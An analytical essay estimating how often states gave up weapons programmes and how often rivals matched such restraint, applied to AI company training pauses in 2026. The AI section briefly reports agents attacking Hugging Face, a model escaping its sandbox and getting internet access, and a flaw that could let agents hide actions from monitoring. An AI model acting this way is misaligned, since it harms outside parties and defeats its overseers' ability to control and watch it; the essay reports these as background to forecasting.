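Suppose a researcher has coded 12 episodes of restraint, and the main rival matched three of them. The raw rate of matching is 25 percent, but with so few cases it could easily differ from the long-run rate by chance. If rivals matched restraint 40 percent of the time in the long run, a random sample of 12 episodes would contain three or fewer matches about 23 percent of the time.

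One standard way to express this uncertainty starts with a prior, a statement of how likely each possible rate seemed before anyone looked at the cases. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Its effect on the estimate is the same as adding one matched and one unmatched episode to the count:

estimate = (matched + 1) ÷ (episodes + 2) = 4 ÷ 14 = 29 percent

The same method gives a 95 percent interval of about 9 to 54 percent. Someone who accepts the prior and believes the 12 episodes are a fair sample should be 95 percent sure that the long-run rate lies in that range.

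A sceptic might start with a prior equivalent to ten earlier episodes, of which rivals matched only one. Adding the 12 cases gives an estimate of 4 ÷ 22, or 18 percent, with an interval of about 5 to 36 percent. So with 12 cases, the choice of prior still makes a considerable difference.

### Bounds for missing cases

Now suppose the researcher learns that eight more episodes took place but can't find out how they ended. If rivals matched none of the eight, the rate is 3 in 20, or 15 percent. If rivals matched all eight, it is 11 in 20, or 55 percent. The true rate for these 20 episodes lies between those bounds, regardless of why the eight outcomes are missing.

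The bounds widen quickly as more episodes go missing. With 30 missing instead of eight, they run from 7 to 79 percent. A researcher can narrow them only by assuming something about the missing episodes. With eight missing, for example, a researcher who is confident that rivals matched no more than half of them can lower the upper bound from 55 to 35 percent.

These bounds describe only the 20 episodes. Using them to predict another episode adds uncertainty because the sample is small. The 95 percent interval is about 5 to 36 percent if the true count is 3 in 20, and 34 to 74 percent if it is 11 in 20, so a cautious forecaster would have to allow for anything from 5 to 74 percent.

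### Estimating how many are missing

The bounds require a figure for the number of missing cases, and two independent lists can supply one. Suppose one historian has listed 20 episodes and another has listed 15, and six appear on both lists. The second historian found six of the first one's 20 cases, or 30 percent. If that historian also found 30 percent of all cases, then 15 is 30 percent of the total:

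total = 20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50

The two lists contain 29 different episodes between them, so about 21 are missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting how many of those turn up in a second catch.

The estimate is too low if one historian copied from the other. Suppose copying raises the number of shared cases from six to 12. The formula then gives a total of 25, and since the lists contain 23 different cases, only two seem to be missing. The same problem is severe in the lists by Grace and AI Impacts, which have ten and 17 entries and share nine. The formula gives a total of about 19, and the lists already contain 18 different technologies, which implies that only one is missing.

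Fame has the same effect as copying, because two historians who never read each other will both include the best-known cases. The opposite error occurs when compilers look for different things. Lists made by peace campaigners and by opposition politicians would share few cases, so the formula would give too high a total.

Two lists of arms control initiatives show how unstable the estimate is. In *Arms Control without Treaties?* (1998), Bunn and Holloway picked out nine American and Soviet measures as the most important. Bidgood and Revill studied three, and only the nuclear initiatives of 1991 appear on both lists. The formula gives a total of 27. But if a coder treats Gorbachev's 1985 test moratorium as part of the earlier list's entry on nuclear testing, the lists share two cases and the total drops to 13 or 14. Neither list was an attempt to find every case, so neither total is very reliable.

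### Weighting the cases that were found

If some kinds of episode are more likely to be recorded than others, a researcher can give more weight to the less likely kinds by counting each recorded case as one divided by its probability of being recorded. This applies the reasoning behind the odds formula to kinds of case, which a researcher can recognise without knowing how the cases ended.

Suppose eight of the 12 invented episodes were public announcements, each with a 0.8 probability of being recorded, and four were quiet decisions, each with a 0.2 probability. The eight then stand for 10 real episodes and the four stand for 20. If all three matches followed public announcements, they stand for 3.75 episodes, and the weighted rate is 3.75 in 30, or 12.5 percent, which is half the raw rate.

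Weighting makes the result depend heavily on a few cases. Learning that a rival matched one of the quiet decisions would raise the rate from 12.5 to 29 percent. The recording probabilities are also guesses, and a probability of 0.1 for quiet decisions would double their weight.

The method does not work for episodes that never enter the record, because there is nothing to weight. If ten secret decisions left no trace, the researcher can only give worst-case bounds, which in this example run from 9 to 34 percent.

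The *CBM Dataset Manual* describes a data set of confidence-building measures between rival states, such as steps to reduce the risk of surprise attack. The data set covers 125 rivalries that existed in or after 1939, with 5,959 yearly observations. It defines the measures as "reciprocated", so it excludes any step that a rival ignored. Anyone who used these data to calculate how often rivals matched each other's steps would get 100 percent, and no weighting could correct that figure.

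### Linked episodes

The interval of 9 to 54 percent also assumes that each episode is a separate piece of evidence. Several decisions within one rivalry involve many of the same officials and grievances, so the third and fourth tell us less than the first. Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent cases the sample is worth:

effective number = episodes ÷ (1 + (episodes per rivalry − 1) × correlation)

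The correlation is 0 if outcomes within a rivalry are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose the 12 episodes come from three rivalries, with four in each, and the correlation is two-thirds. The effective number of episodes is 12 ÷ (1 + 3 × 2/3), or four. One match in four gives an interval of about 5 to 72 percent.

Most well-documented initiatives come from a single rivalry, between the United States and the Soviet Union. If outcomes within a rivalry have a correlation of 0.2, twelve episodes provide less information than four independent ones, and even a thousand would provide less than five. Nobody can measure this correlation from one rivalry alone, because doing so requires comparing several rivalries.

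One attempt at restraint can also make later attempts either less or more likely. Bunn and Holloway suggest that the failure of Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts in the 1950s may have convinced older Soviet leaders that unilateral measures achieved little beyond propaganda. The same experience, and the better relations after the Cuban missile crisis, may have encouraged a younger generation to try again in the 1980s.

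### How often states held back from nuclear weapons

Only the nuclear lists support an estimate of the rate of holding back. The estimates in the table combine a uniform prior with the counts from Bleek and from Monteiro and Debs.

| Who counts, and what counts as holding back | Count | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that at least explored the bomb; any that didn't acquire it | 21 of 31 | 68% | 50–81% |
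| Countries that launched a programme; any that didn't acquire it | 7 of 17 | 41% | 22–64% |
| Finished programmes; any that ended without a bomb | 19 of 29 | 66% | 47–80% |
| The same, leaving out 15 doubtful endings | 4 of 14 | 29% | 12–55% |
| The same, treating the 15 as countries that would have gone ahead | 4 of 29 | 14% | 6–31% |

A complete list describes the past without sampling error. The intervals matter only to someone using these countries as a sample to infer what similar countries would do.

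The last two rows count only four programmes as unilateral restraint, those of Algeria and Switzerland and the two in Yugoslavia. These countries had an adversary and no nuclear-armed ally, and they stopped without a known bargain or a defeat in war. The 15 doubtful endings are ten programmes in countries with a nuclear-armed ally, three in countries with no identified adversary, and those of Iraq and Libya. The worst case assumes that all 15 countries would have built the bomb if left alone. This is harsh, since Sweden's government seems to have had a real choice. The 66 percent in the third row is the opposite extreme.

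The treatment of these 15 programmes therefore affects the rate more than any other choice, moving it by 52 percentage points. Excluding countries that explored a programme but never launched one moves it by 27. Other choices matter much less. Using the total of 16 launched programmes in Bleek's other abstract lowers the 41 percent rate to 38. Counting each country once, by how its last programme ended, lowers the 66 percent rate to 60. Including the Iranian and Syrian programmes that have no end date gives bounds of 61 and 68 percent.

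The true rate is probably higher, because these lists are more likely to miss a country that stopped than one that built a bomb. If ten more countries explored building a bomb and stopped without being discovered, the rate in the first row would rise from 68 to 76 percent. A second list can't show whether there were ten such countries or none, because scholars of proliferation work from the same histories and largely list the same countries.

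A fair range for the rate of voluntary restraint among countries with a nuclear programme is therefore 14 to 66 percent. The evidence shows that some states have given up a powerful weapon programme before it succeeded, but not whether doing so voluntarily was common.

### How often nuclear adversaries followed

Sixteen of the nuclear cases involved an adversary, and none of those adversaries gave up its own weapons or programme within five years. With a uniform prior, the estimated rate at which adversaries match restraint is 1 in 18, or 6 percent, with an interval from almost zero to 20 percent.

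The count depends on who qualifies as an adversary. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, count a country as an adversary if a government saw it as an independent and direct threat serious enough to warrant nuclear weapons. Counting Argentina and Brazil as each other's adversaries, although they fail that test, raises the raw rate from zero to 11 percent, with an interval of 3 to 33 percent. Because the two stopped together, it may be fairer to count them as one match in 17, or 6 percent.

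The 16 cases are also not independent, because the Soviet Union, China and the United States repeatedly appear as the adversary. Moscow's refusal to disarm in response to Sweden's restraint is hardly separate evidence from its refusal to do so in response to Switzerland's. If the 16 cases provide only as much information as four independent ones, the upper end of the interval rises from 20 to 52 percent.

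The nuclear record can't support a useful rate for rivals of similar strength that don't yet have the weapon. It contains three such cases, the rival didn't match the restraint in any of them, and the interval for the rate of matching runs from 1 to 60 percent.

### How often rivals answered American and Soviet initiatives

Bunn and Holloway's list gives a much higher rate of matching. In 1998, when the Russian and American legislatures were holding up treaties, they were looking for a way to continue nuclear reductions and hoped each country could act without waiting for a treaty. The right-hand column shows whether each of their nine measures meets the definition of unilateral restraint.

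| Measure | Response | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet troop cuts, 1953–61 | The United States dismissed them as propaganda | Excluded: troops, not a technology |
| Halts to nuclear testing, 1958–61 and 1963 | The other side also stopped, both times | Two matched episodes |
| Withdrawal of missiles from Cuba, 1962 | The United States withdrew its missiles from Turkey under a secret deal | Excluded: a bargain |
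| No nuclear weapons in orbit, 1963–67 | Both sides refrained until a treaty took over | Matched |
| No attacks on reconnaissance satellites | Neither side attacked | Matched |
| American delay on missile defence, after 1967 | Soviet work stopped at one site near Moscow | Partly matched |
| Soviet halt to anti-satellite tests, from 1983 | Congress stopped American tests against objects in space in 1986 | Matched |
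| Soviet cut of 500,000 troops, 1988 | NATO made concessions on other weapons | Excluded: troops, not a technology |
| American withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later | Matched |

Several of these codes are debatable. The Reagan administration answered the Soviet halt on anti-satellite weapons by testing such a weapon in 1985, and a coder who looked only at that response would have recorded no match. Congress cut off the funding a year later, against the administration's policy. A government deciding whether to hold back may therefore need to predict how several institutions in the rival country will respond, and they may disagree.

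The list also leaves out some well-known failures. Between 1966 and 1979 the United States stopped increasing its number of long-range land- and submarine-based missiles, while the Soviet Union kept building. Bunn and Holloway exclude this case because the United States was fitting its missiles with multiple warheads, so the number of warheads that could hit the Soviet Union did not fall, and because they know of no American request for reciprocity. They note that Albert Carnesale and Richard Haass did count it, and concluded that there was "no reason to believe" the Soviet Union responded positively on offensive weapons. The two pairs agree on the facts but reach opposite conclusions because they use different rules for including cases.

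Adding this case, the 1985 test moratorium, and the renunciation of biological weapons gives three unmatched episodes. But adding only failures would select cases by outcome. Bunn and Holloway also describe two matched episodes outside their numbered list. After President Kennedy's death, both sides cut actual or planned production of material for nuclear weapons, and in 1992 Congress followed the Soviet halt to testing with a US halt.

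| Rule | Matched | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine measures; any conciliatory response counts | 8 of 9 | 89% | 55–97% |
| Only unilateral restraint over a technology; full matches only | 6 of 7 | 86% | 47–97% |
| The same, plus the three unmatched episodes | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| The same, plus the two matched episodes as well | 8 of 12 | 67% | 39–86% |
| The same 12, if a match must last five years or until a treaty | 6 of 12 | 50% | 25–75% |

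Adding the three failures causes the largest change, 26 percentage points. The last row omits the 1958 test moratorium, which McDonnell counted as both a success and a failure. It also omits the production cuts, on the assumption that they lapsed when cooperation broke down soon afterwards.

The intervals treat the 12 episodes as independent, although they all come from one rivalry. If they provide only about as much information as four independent cases, the interval for the last row widens from 25–75 percent to 15–85 percent. In summary, superpower initiatives that became well known were matched somewhere between half and nine-tenths of the time, but the rate for all initiatives could be well outside that range.

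The true success rate is probably lower than the recorded one. Bunn and Holloway say that several other attempts in the 1970s had little success, but they don't list all of them. In one, President Carter wanted to cancel the neutron bomb and sought Soviet concessions on other weapons, since Moscow had no neutron bomb to give up. Moscow proposed that both countries renounce the weapon, and Washington rejected this as inadequate.

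### Offers that depend on the reply

Many of the matches were also partly arranged in advance. Bunn and Holloway find that most of the successes were conditional on a specified step by the rival. They believe that secret talks preceded all the successful conditional measures between the Cuban missile crisis and the end of the 1960s.

Six of the 12 episodes were conditional: the two test halts, the restraint on weapons in orbit, the delay on missile defence, the halt to anti-satellite tests and the cuts in production. Rivals fully matched five of these six (83 percent) and three of the other six (50 percent). With so few cases, the intervals for the two rates overlap heavily, at 42 to 96 percent and 18 to 82 percent, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

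Even if the gap between the 83 and 50 percent figures is real, it doesn't show that attaching conditions makes a rival more willing to reciprocate. When a state offers to stop only if its rival does, and the rival refuses, the state usually carries on. Since no restraint takes place, the refusal never enters a list of restraint episodes, and nearly every conditional episode on the list will look matched. Officials who doubt that a rival will respond are also less likely to make an offer at all, according to research that Bunn and Holloway cite. A government considering an unconditional halt should therefore give more weight to the 50 percent figure than to the 83 percent one, although six cases are a weak basis for either.

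Other studies of initiatives add little precision. Rose's six American cases include some successes and some failures, which alone narrows the success rate only to between 1 in 6 and 5 in 6. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) study includes two turning points where the United States held back. Even if rivals matched neither, as Trachtenberg and colleagues argue, the 95 percent interval for the matching rate reaches 71 percent. Finding "virtually no empirical evidence" that restraint leads to restraint is therefore compatible with rivals matching it more than half the time.

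### Why arms races don't yield a rate

Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, collected arms races between rival states to study whether such races lead to war or deter it. They thought a selection effect might have prevented earlier studies from telling the two apart. peacesciencer's *Conventional Arms Races During Periods of Rivalry*, which documents a software version of their data, reports 71 races, each recorded with an identifier, the two states, and its start and end years.

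Subtracting these 71 races from the 125 rivalries in the confidence-building data does not show that the other 54, or 43 percent, held back. The two collections cover different periods, and a single rivalry can produce several races. Some of the pairs that never raced may also have lacked the money or the desire to race. Calculating a base rate of restraint would require data on states that could have joined a race and declined, but the race data contain only pairs that did race.

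The end of an arms race is also a poor measure of matching. Two states may stop because one held back and the other followed, but also because they signed a treaty, went to war or ran out of money. The end date doesn't show which of these happened, so we can't use the arms race data to calculate how often states held back or how often their rivals matched them.

Pooling the other two sets of cases would not produce a useful rate of matching. There were no matches in the 16 nuclear cases and eight in the 12 superpower initiatives, for a pooled rate of eight in 28, or 29 percent. The nuclear cases mostly show whether a great power disarmed after a much weaker country stopped, while the initiatives show how two roughly equal powers responded to each other, often after private talks. The pooled rate depends on how many cases of each kind are on the lists. If historians documented another 20 small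 countries that gave up on the bomb while their adversaries kept it, the rate would fall to 17 percent, even though relations between equal powers had not changed.

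## What the rate suggests for AI

To apply these rates to AI, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the past cases that resemble AI closely enough to supply a starting estimate. The forecaster then adjusts the rate for that class to account for stated differences between AI and those cases. Both steps need judgement, and giving a separate number for each adjustment lets readers change the ones they disagree with.

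### Which past cases resemble AI

Countries with a nuclear programme are the closest comparison for whether an actor will give up something it badly wants, and their rate of voluntary restraint was somewhere between 14 and 66 percent. Countries that only explored the bomb are a poor comparison, because the leading AI companies are long past exploring. These companies are also a selected group. Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* facing "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". People who answered no founded no companies, so they are missing from any list of AI developers.

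The nuclear programmes are a bad guide to whether a rival would follow, since they mostly show a great power ignoring a much weaker country. AI developers are closely matched. The leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months, according to a passage from Amodei's essay that StanislavKrym (2026) quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The American and Soviet initiatives are a better match because they also involved near equals.

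A company that stops without setting conditions resembles the six superpower episodes in which the restraint was unconditional. The rival fully matched three of the six, a rate of 50 percent with an interval of 18 to 82 percent.

Conditional offers tend to drop out of the record when a rival refuses them, and AI companies have already made or discussed some. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter post, mentions an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down that applied only if every rival did the same. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies in September. At the end of November Amodei was still asking for laws to slow everyone down together, so neither idea seems to have produced a joint pause, and a future historian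 who lists only the pauses that happened will miss both.

The time scale also has to be shorter. A five-year test of matching makes sense for missiles, but AI pauses have lasted days or weeks. A workable rule is that a rival matches a pause if it stops the same kind of work for a similar length of time, starting within three months of the pause becoming public. The three-month limit is arbitrary. It would count Gorbachev's reply to Bush in 1991 but exclude the American halt to anti-satellite tests, which came three years after the Soviet one.

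### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in 2026. The first pause came after a swarm of its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian news report, dates this pause to July. The pause had evidently ended by late September, when OpenAI paused again.

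The second pause is better documented, though its causes and dates are still somewhat unclear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Teknisk Ukeblad instead links the decision to pause to OpenAI's disclosure, hours earlier, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start on 20 September. But Teknisk Ukeblad places the decision on a Friday, which must have been 25 September, making the pause six days long. Perhaps the company stopped some work first and the rest later.

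OpenAI had said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and in that sense it kept its promise. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and restarted. OpenAI alone judged whether this was enough. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety groups, reported that a review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

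There is no sign that a rival stopped training in those 11 days. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, but probably not to take advantage of its competitor's trouble. The launch came three days before the Friday announcement, and a model takes more than two days to train. Selling a finished model is also different from training the next one. Anthropic is best coded as having continued training.

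It is hard to judge how much OpenAI gave up. Eleven days is about 12 percent of a three-month lead. The company also stopped using its frontier models internally, which matters when the models help build their successors. But it was short of computing power. Siddiqui reports that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT tier because use of its latest model was straining capacity. If chips that were idle during the pause could serve customers instead, the company gave up less.

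Both pauses meet the entry conditions, since OpenAI could have kept training and its rivals were free to. They are still marginal cases, because pausing training to fix a fault is different from giving it up.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's restraint in the autumn is closer to the usual idea of holding back, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first long stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wanted the time to better secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished system) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended).

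According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic is continuing small-scale research and will extend the delay in pretraining its next model if it is not satisfied in January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. It is also holding back the general release of some newer models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

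Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If the next model is delayed by the full six weeks, that uses up 46 percent of a three-month lead over an American rival, or 12 to 23 percent of a lead of six to 12 months over a Chinese rival.

An earlier episode may have involved a larger sacrifice. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wrote in October about holding back a model called Mythos from February to June, and estimated that Anthropic had given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, no AI developer has described giving up more through restraint. He made the estimate months later, though, and he had a reason to stress the sacrifice, as statesmen do when they write their memoirs.

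Outsiders can do little to check the autumn delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see the day pretraining starts. The best evidence of a delay is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. In it, the company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. The prospectus doesn't show how much the company gave up. If Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway, as a commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered, it gave up almost nothing.

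The company kept selling in the meantime. It released two updated models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Delaying a training run that the public can't see, while current products still reach customers, fits the pattern of giving up whatever is easiest to give up. Moving more than 100 engineers is harder to explain that way, because their old teams lose them even if no one outside the company notices.

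Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. If it finished such a model every three months, it would do that research without its newest model about 15 percent of the time. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, which at the same pace would be 66 to 99 percent of the time. The voluntary wait is therefore a much smaller sacrifice than the one he thinks all frontier companies should make together.

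Rivals have kept releasing models so far. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a polemical article and a weak source, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. The first launches came before the prospectus revealed Anthropic's delay. Google must have been working on the last model well before then, so its timing is poor evidence that Google exploited the delay. Google says this last model ranks first on an index of coding agents. If that is correct, the best available performance on one measure rose while Anthropic waited.

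Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman responded by calling for limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people (Landymore 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. A coder should record a call like Altman's as a declaration and wait to see whether any training stops.

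### A promise that a rival did match, in part

The nearest thing to a match in 2026 concerned outside inspection. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. A company that lets in inspectors doesn't give up a technology, so the count excludes this episode, but it shows what happens to such a promise once a rival has to carry it out.

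OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, about nine weeks later. One of them, Apollo Research, is to place a team of six inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the access Altman promised.

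Anthropic may have fallen short as well. In a later post, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that neither company is giving evaluators the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect. The right code is "declared by both, partly carried out". It is also unclear how much Anthropic's example mattered. A White House accord that autumn recommended similar steps across the industry, and OpenAI presented its agreements as a way of meeting the accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

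Amodei thinks companies copy one another's safety practices partly because they lose recruits to companies that have them. Anthropic asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in it. He thinks customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Thezvi suspects that some recruits cite the practice only because they want the job, and objects that a company trying to lead by example also pushes others to race. Even if Amodei is right, rivals should be more likely to copy a practice they can adopt while continuing to compete than to copy a delay.

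### The codes so far

The table gives the position on 1 December 2026, treating OpenAI and Anthropic as each other's main rival.

| Episode | Held | Matched | Exploited | Cost to the restrainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June | Yes, then ended | Unknown | Unknown | Much of a several-month lead, by Amodei's account |
| OpenAI's first pause, summer | Ended by late September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
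| OpenAI's second pause, September | Until 1 October | No sign of it | No sign of it | Six to 11 days of training |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Still running | Not so far | Too recent to code | At least six weeks, if the original date was firm |
| Anthropic's hold on new releases | Still running | Too recent to code | Too recent to code | Unknown |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Still running, as a trial | Too recent to code | Too recent to code | Probably small |

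Only three of these six episodes have finished. One seems to have gone unmatched, and the other two could be counted as matched or unmatched, so the rate of matching is between zero and 67 percent. All six also come from two companies within ten months, and several were reactions to the same fears, so they can't narrow the historical range.

Nobody yet knows whether any of these acts of restraint delayed AI worldwide. When rivals are a few months apart, a six-week pause delays the most advanced capability only if no competitor reaches it in the meantime.

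### What companies choose to announce

Every entry in the table comes from a disclosure that a company or its chief executive chose to make, or that a law required. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. Anthropic's delay first appeared in its prospectus, in a list of risks for investors. Five weeks later, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported it as a revelation. A company that isn't about to sell shares doesn't need to publish a prospectus.

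The filter could push the apparent rate of matching in either direction. Companies have reason to publicise restraint that attracts recruits or supports a law they want, and to stay quiet about a pause that merely embarrassed them. A rival might also match a pause without saying so, because its managers don't want customers to know that the next model is late. The table has no entry for Google or any Chinese developer, but this is only weak evidence that they never held back, because outsiders can't tell a secret pause from no pause.

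Attacks on outside companies are harder to hide, so pauses that follow them are probably over-represented in the record. That would make AI developers seem to pause mainly after accidents.

### How AI differs from the older cases

As AI Impacts expected, AI developers capture the value of their technology more directly than anyone would have captured the value of geoengineering or nuclear power. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. An AI company that falls behind may lose customers within months, as Tiger Management did when it refused to buy technology shares, whereas a government that dropped a bomb programme had no customers to lose. This difference lowers both the rate at which developers hold back and the rate at which others match their restraint.

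Past restraint was easier where a technology had no profitable uses during its development. AI has many, which makes deep restraint harder and shallow restraint easier. Giving up the whole technology means giving up current and future income, so few companies will do it. But a company with good products on sale still has income while it postpones the next one, so it can afford a short delay more easily than a weapons programme could, since a weapons programme earns nothing until it succeeds.

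AI has only a few leading developers, which helps each to watch the others. The Soviet Union and the United States each had one rival to worry about, but an AI company that pauses needs several others to stop as well if it wants to slow the whole field.

Verification is weak, and Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to making any commitment to slow down verifiable. Soviet officers doubted that the United States had really given up biological weapons, and a rival that has similar doubts about a pause has little reason to join it. A rival can also claim to have stopped while continuing to work. Evaluators with real access would reduce both problems, so the terms on which companies admit them affect how likely rivals are to match a pause.

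The remaining difference, that an AI system might escape its developer's control by itself, favours restraint. A stolen or mishandled nuclear weapon could hurt its owner, but nobody expected one to break out of the laboratory on its own. Amodei argues that every frontier company should behave as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, because similar but milder incidents have occurred across the industry. He thinks pausing in 2023 would have made little sense, since the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but that the reasons to slow down have grown as models have become more capable. If companies share the danger, a rival may stop to protect itself, even if the first company's example doesn't influence it.

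Shared danger does not always lead to restraint, though, because a company may think its rivals are more dangerous than it is. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave an example in which things go well 80 percent of the time if the careful company gets there first and 60 percent if somebody else does. Suppose the company has a 50 percent chance of being first, so that the overall chance of a good outcome is 70 percent. If a pause on its own cuts its chance of being first to 30 percent, it breaks even only if the time raises its own figure from 80 to 93 percent:

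0.3 × 0.93 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.70

If the rival matches the pause, the chance of being first stays at 50 percent and any improvement in safety is a gain. Whether a cautious company should pause can therefore depend on how often rivals do the same, which is the most uncertain number in the historical record.

### Whether to rely on history at all

The main argument for starting from the historical range is that forecasters who reason only from the details of a case can usually find details to support the answer they started with. People in 1945 also thought nuclear weapons were unlike any earlier technology, and some countries still gave them up. Some differences between AI and the older cases make restraint more likely and others make it less likely, so they need not change the estimate much.

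The opposing argument is that no past case combines the features that matter. Few if any earlier technologies could have multiplied economic output tenfold, and none of the weapons on the lists helped to design its successor. Amodei believes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it increasingly does the work of building the next generation. If research doubles in speed, a six-week pause gives up as much progress as twelve weeks used to bring. A company might then lose more progress with each pause, whereas a government that gave up nerve gas faced roughly the same decision every year.

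This objection is sound, but it weakens the pessimists' case as much as the optimists'. Anyone who claims that rivals never stop is also relying on history, or else on a theory of incentives that has to explain why Gorbachev answered Bush in eight days. If AI is too unusual for any reference class, a wide range of estimates is more justified than a confident prediction that restraint will fail. Acceleration is a better argument for a short forecasting period. A rate drawn from the Cold War might help forecast 2027, but would help very little with a time when AI systems do most of the research.

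### An adjusted estimate

Applying the rate of matching to AI requires a precise question. Suppose a leading AI company unconditionally stops training its next model for at least six weeks before the end of 2027. What is the chance that its main rival does the same within three months of hearing about it?

The estimate starts at 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1, based on the unconditional superpower initiatives. Each difference then multiplies the odds by a factor in the table. These factors are judgements, and nobody has measured them.

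| Consideration | Factor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fame of successful initiatives | ½ | The recorded rate is probably too high |
| Large, privately captured value | ½ | The rival gives up income by stopping |
| Useful products along the way | 1 | They make short delays cheaper but the race more lucrative |
| Few leading developers | 1 | The question concerns only one rival |
| Weak verification | ½ | The rival may doubt the pause, or pretend to match it |
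| Danger to the developer itself | 2 | The rival has its own reason to stop |

The factors multiply to one quarter, which gives odds of 1 to 4, or a 20 percent chance. Applying the same factor to both ends of the historical interval gives a range of 5 to 53 percent.

The factor for danger is the easiest to dispute. A reader who thinks the danger gives a rival no extra reason to stop would replace the 2 with a 1, which lowers the central estimate to 11 percent. One who expects another serious incident to frighten the whole industry might use 4, which raises the estimate to 33 percent. The range understates the uncertainty, because the factors could all be wrong in the same direction.

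The chance that every important rival stops is usually lower than the chance that a given rival does. If three rivals each have a 20 percent chance of stopping and decide independently, all three stop less than 1 percent of the time. If they always act alike, because they face the same danger or the same law, the chance that all three stop is 20 percent. Coordination could therefore matter more than anything a single company does to set an example.

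The other question is whether a leading developer will voluntarily give up the most advanced AI altogether, and the starting range for that is 14 to 66 percent. Halving the odds because AI has private value, halving them again because it yields useful products, and doubling them because it is dangerous gives 8 to 49 percent. That range covers the whole life of a programme, which for Sweden's bomb was 15 years, and it can't be reliably converted into a yearly rate. For the next year or two, the companies' statements are better evidence. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. OpenAI intends to keep building. The chance that either company gives up in that period is probably below the bottom of the historical range.

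Short pauses are more common, since two of the leading companies announced at least one in the second half of 2026. But nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many other companies were tempted to pause and didn't, or paused without announcing it.

Anthropic's delay will be the first useful test of the estimate. By the end of February 2027, three months after Amodei's essay, someone coding the case should know whether pretraining started in January and whether OpenAI postponed anything comparable. One case should not move the estimate much. If the 20 percent estimate is given the weight of five past episodes, a match would raise it to 33 percent and another unmatched pause would lower it to 17 percent.
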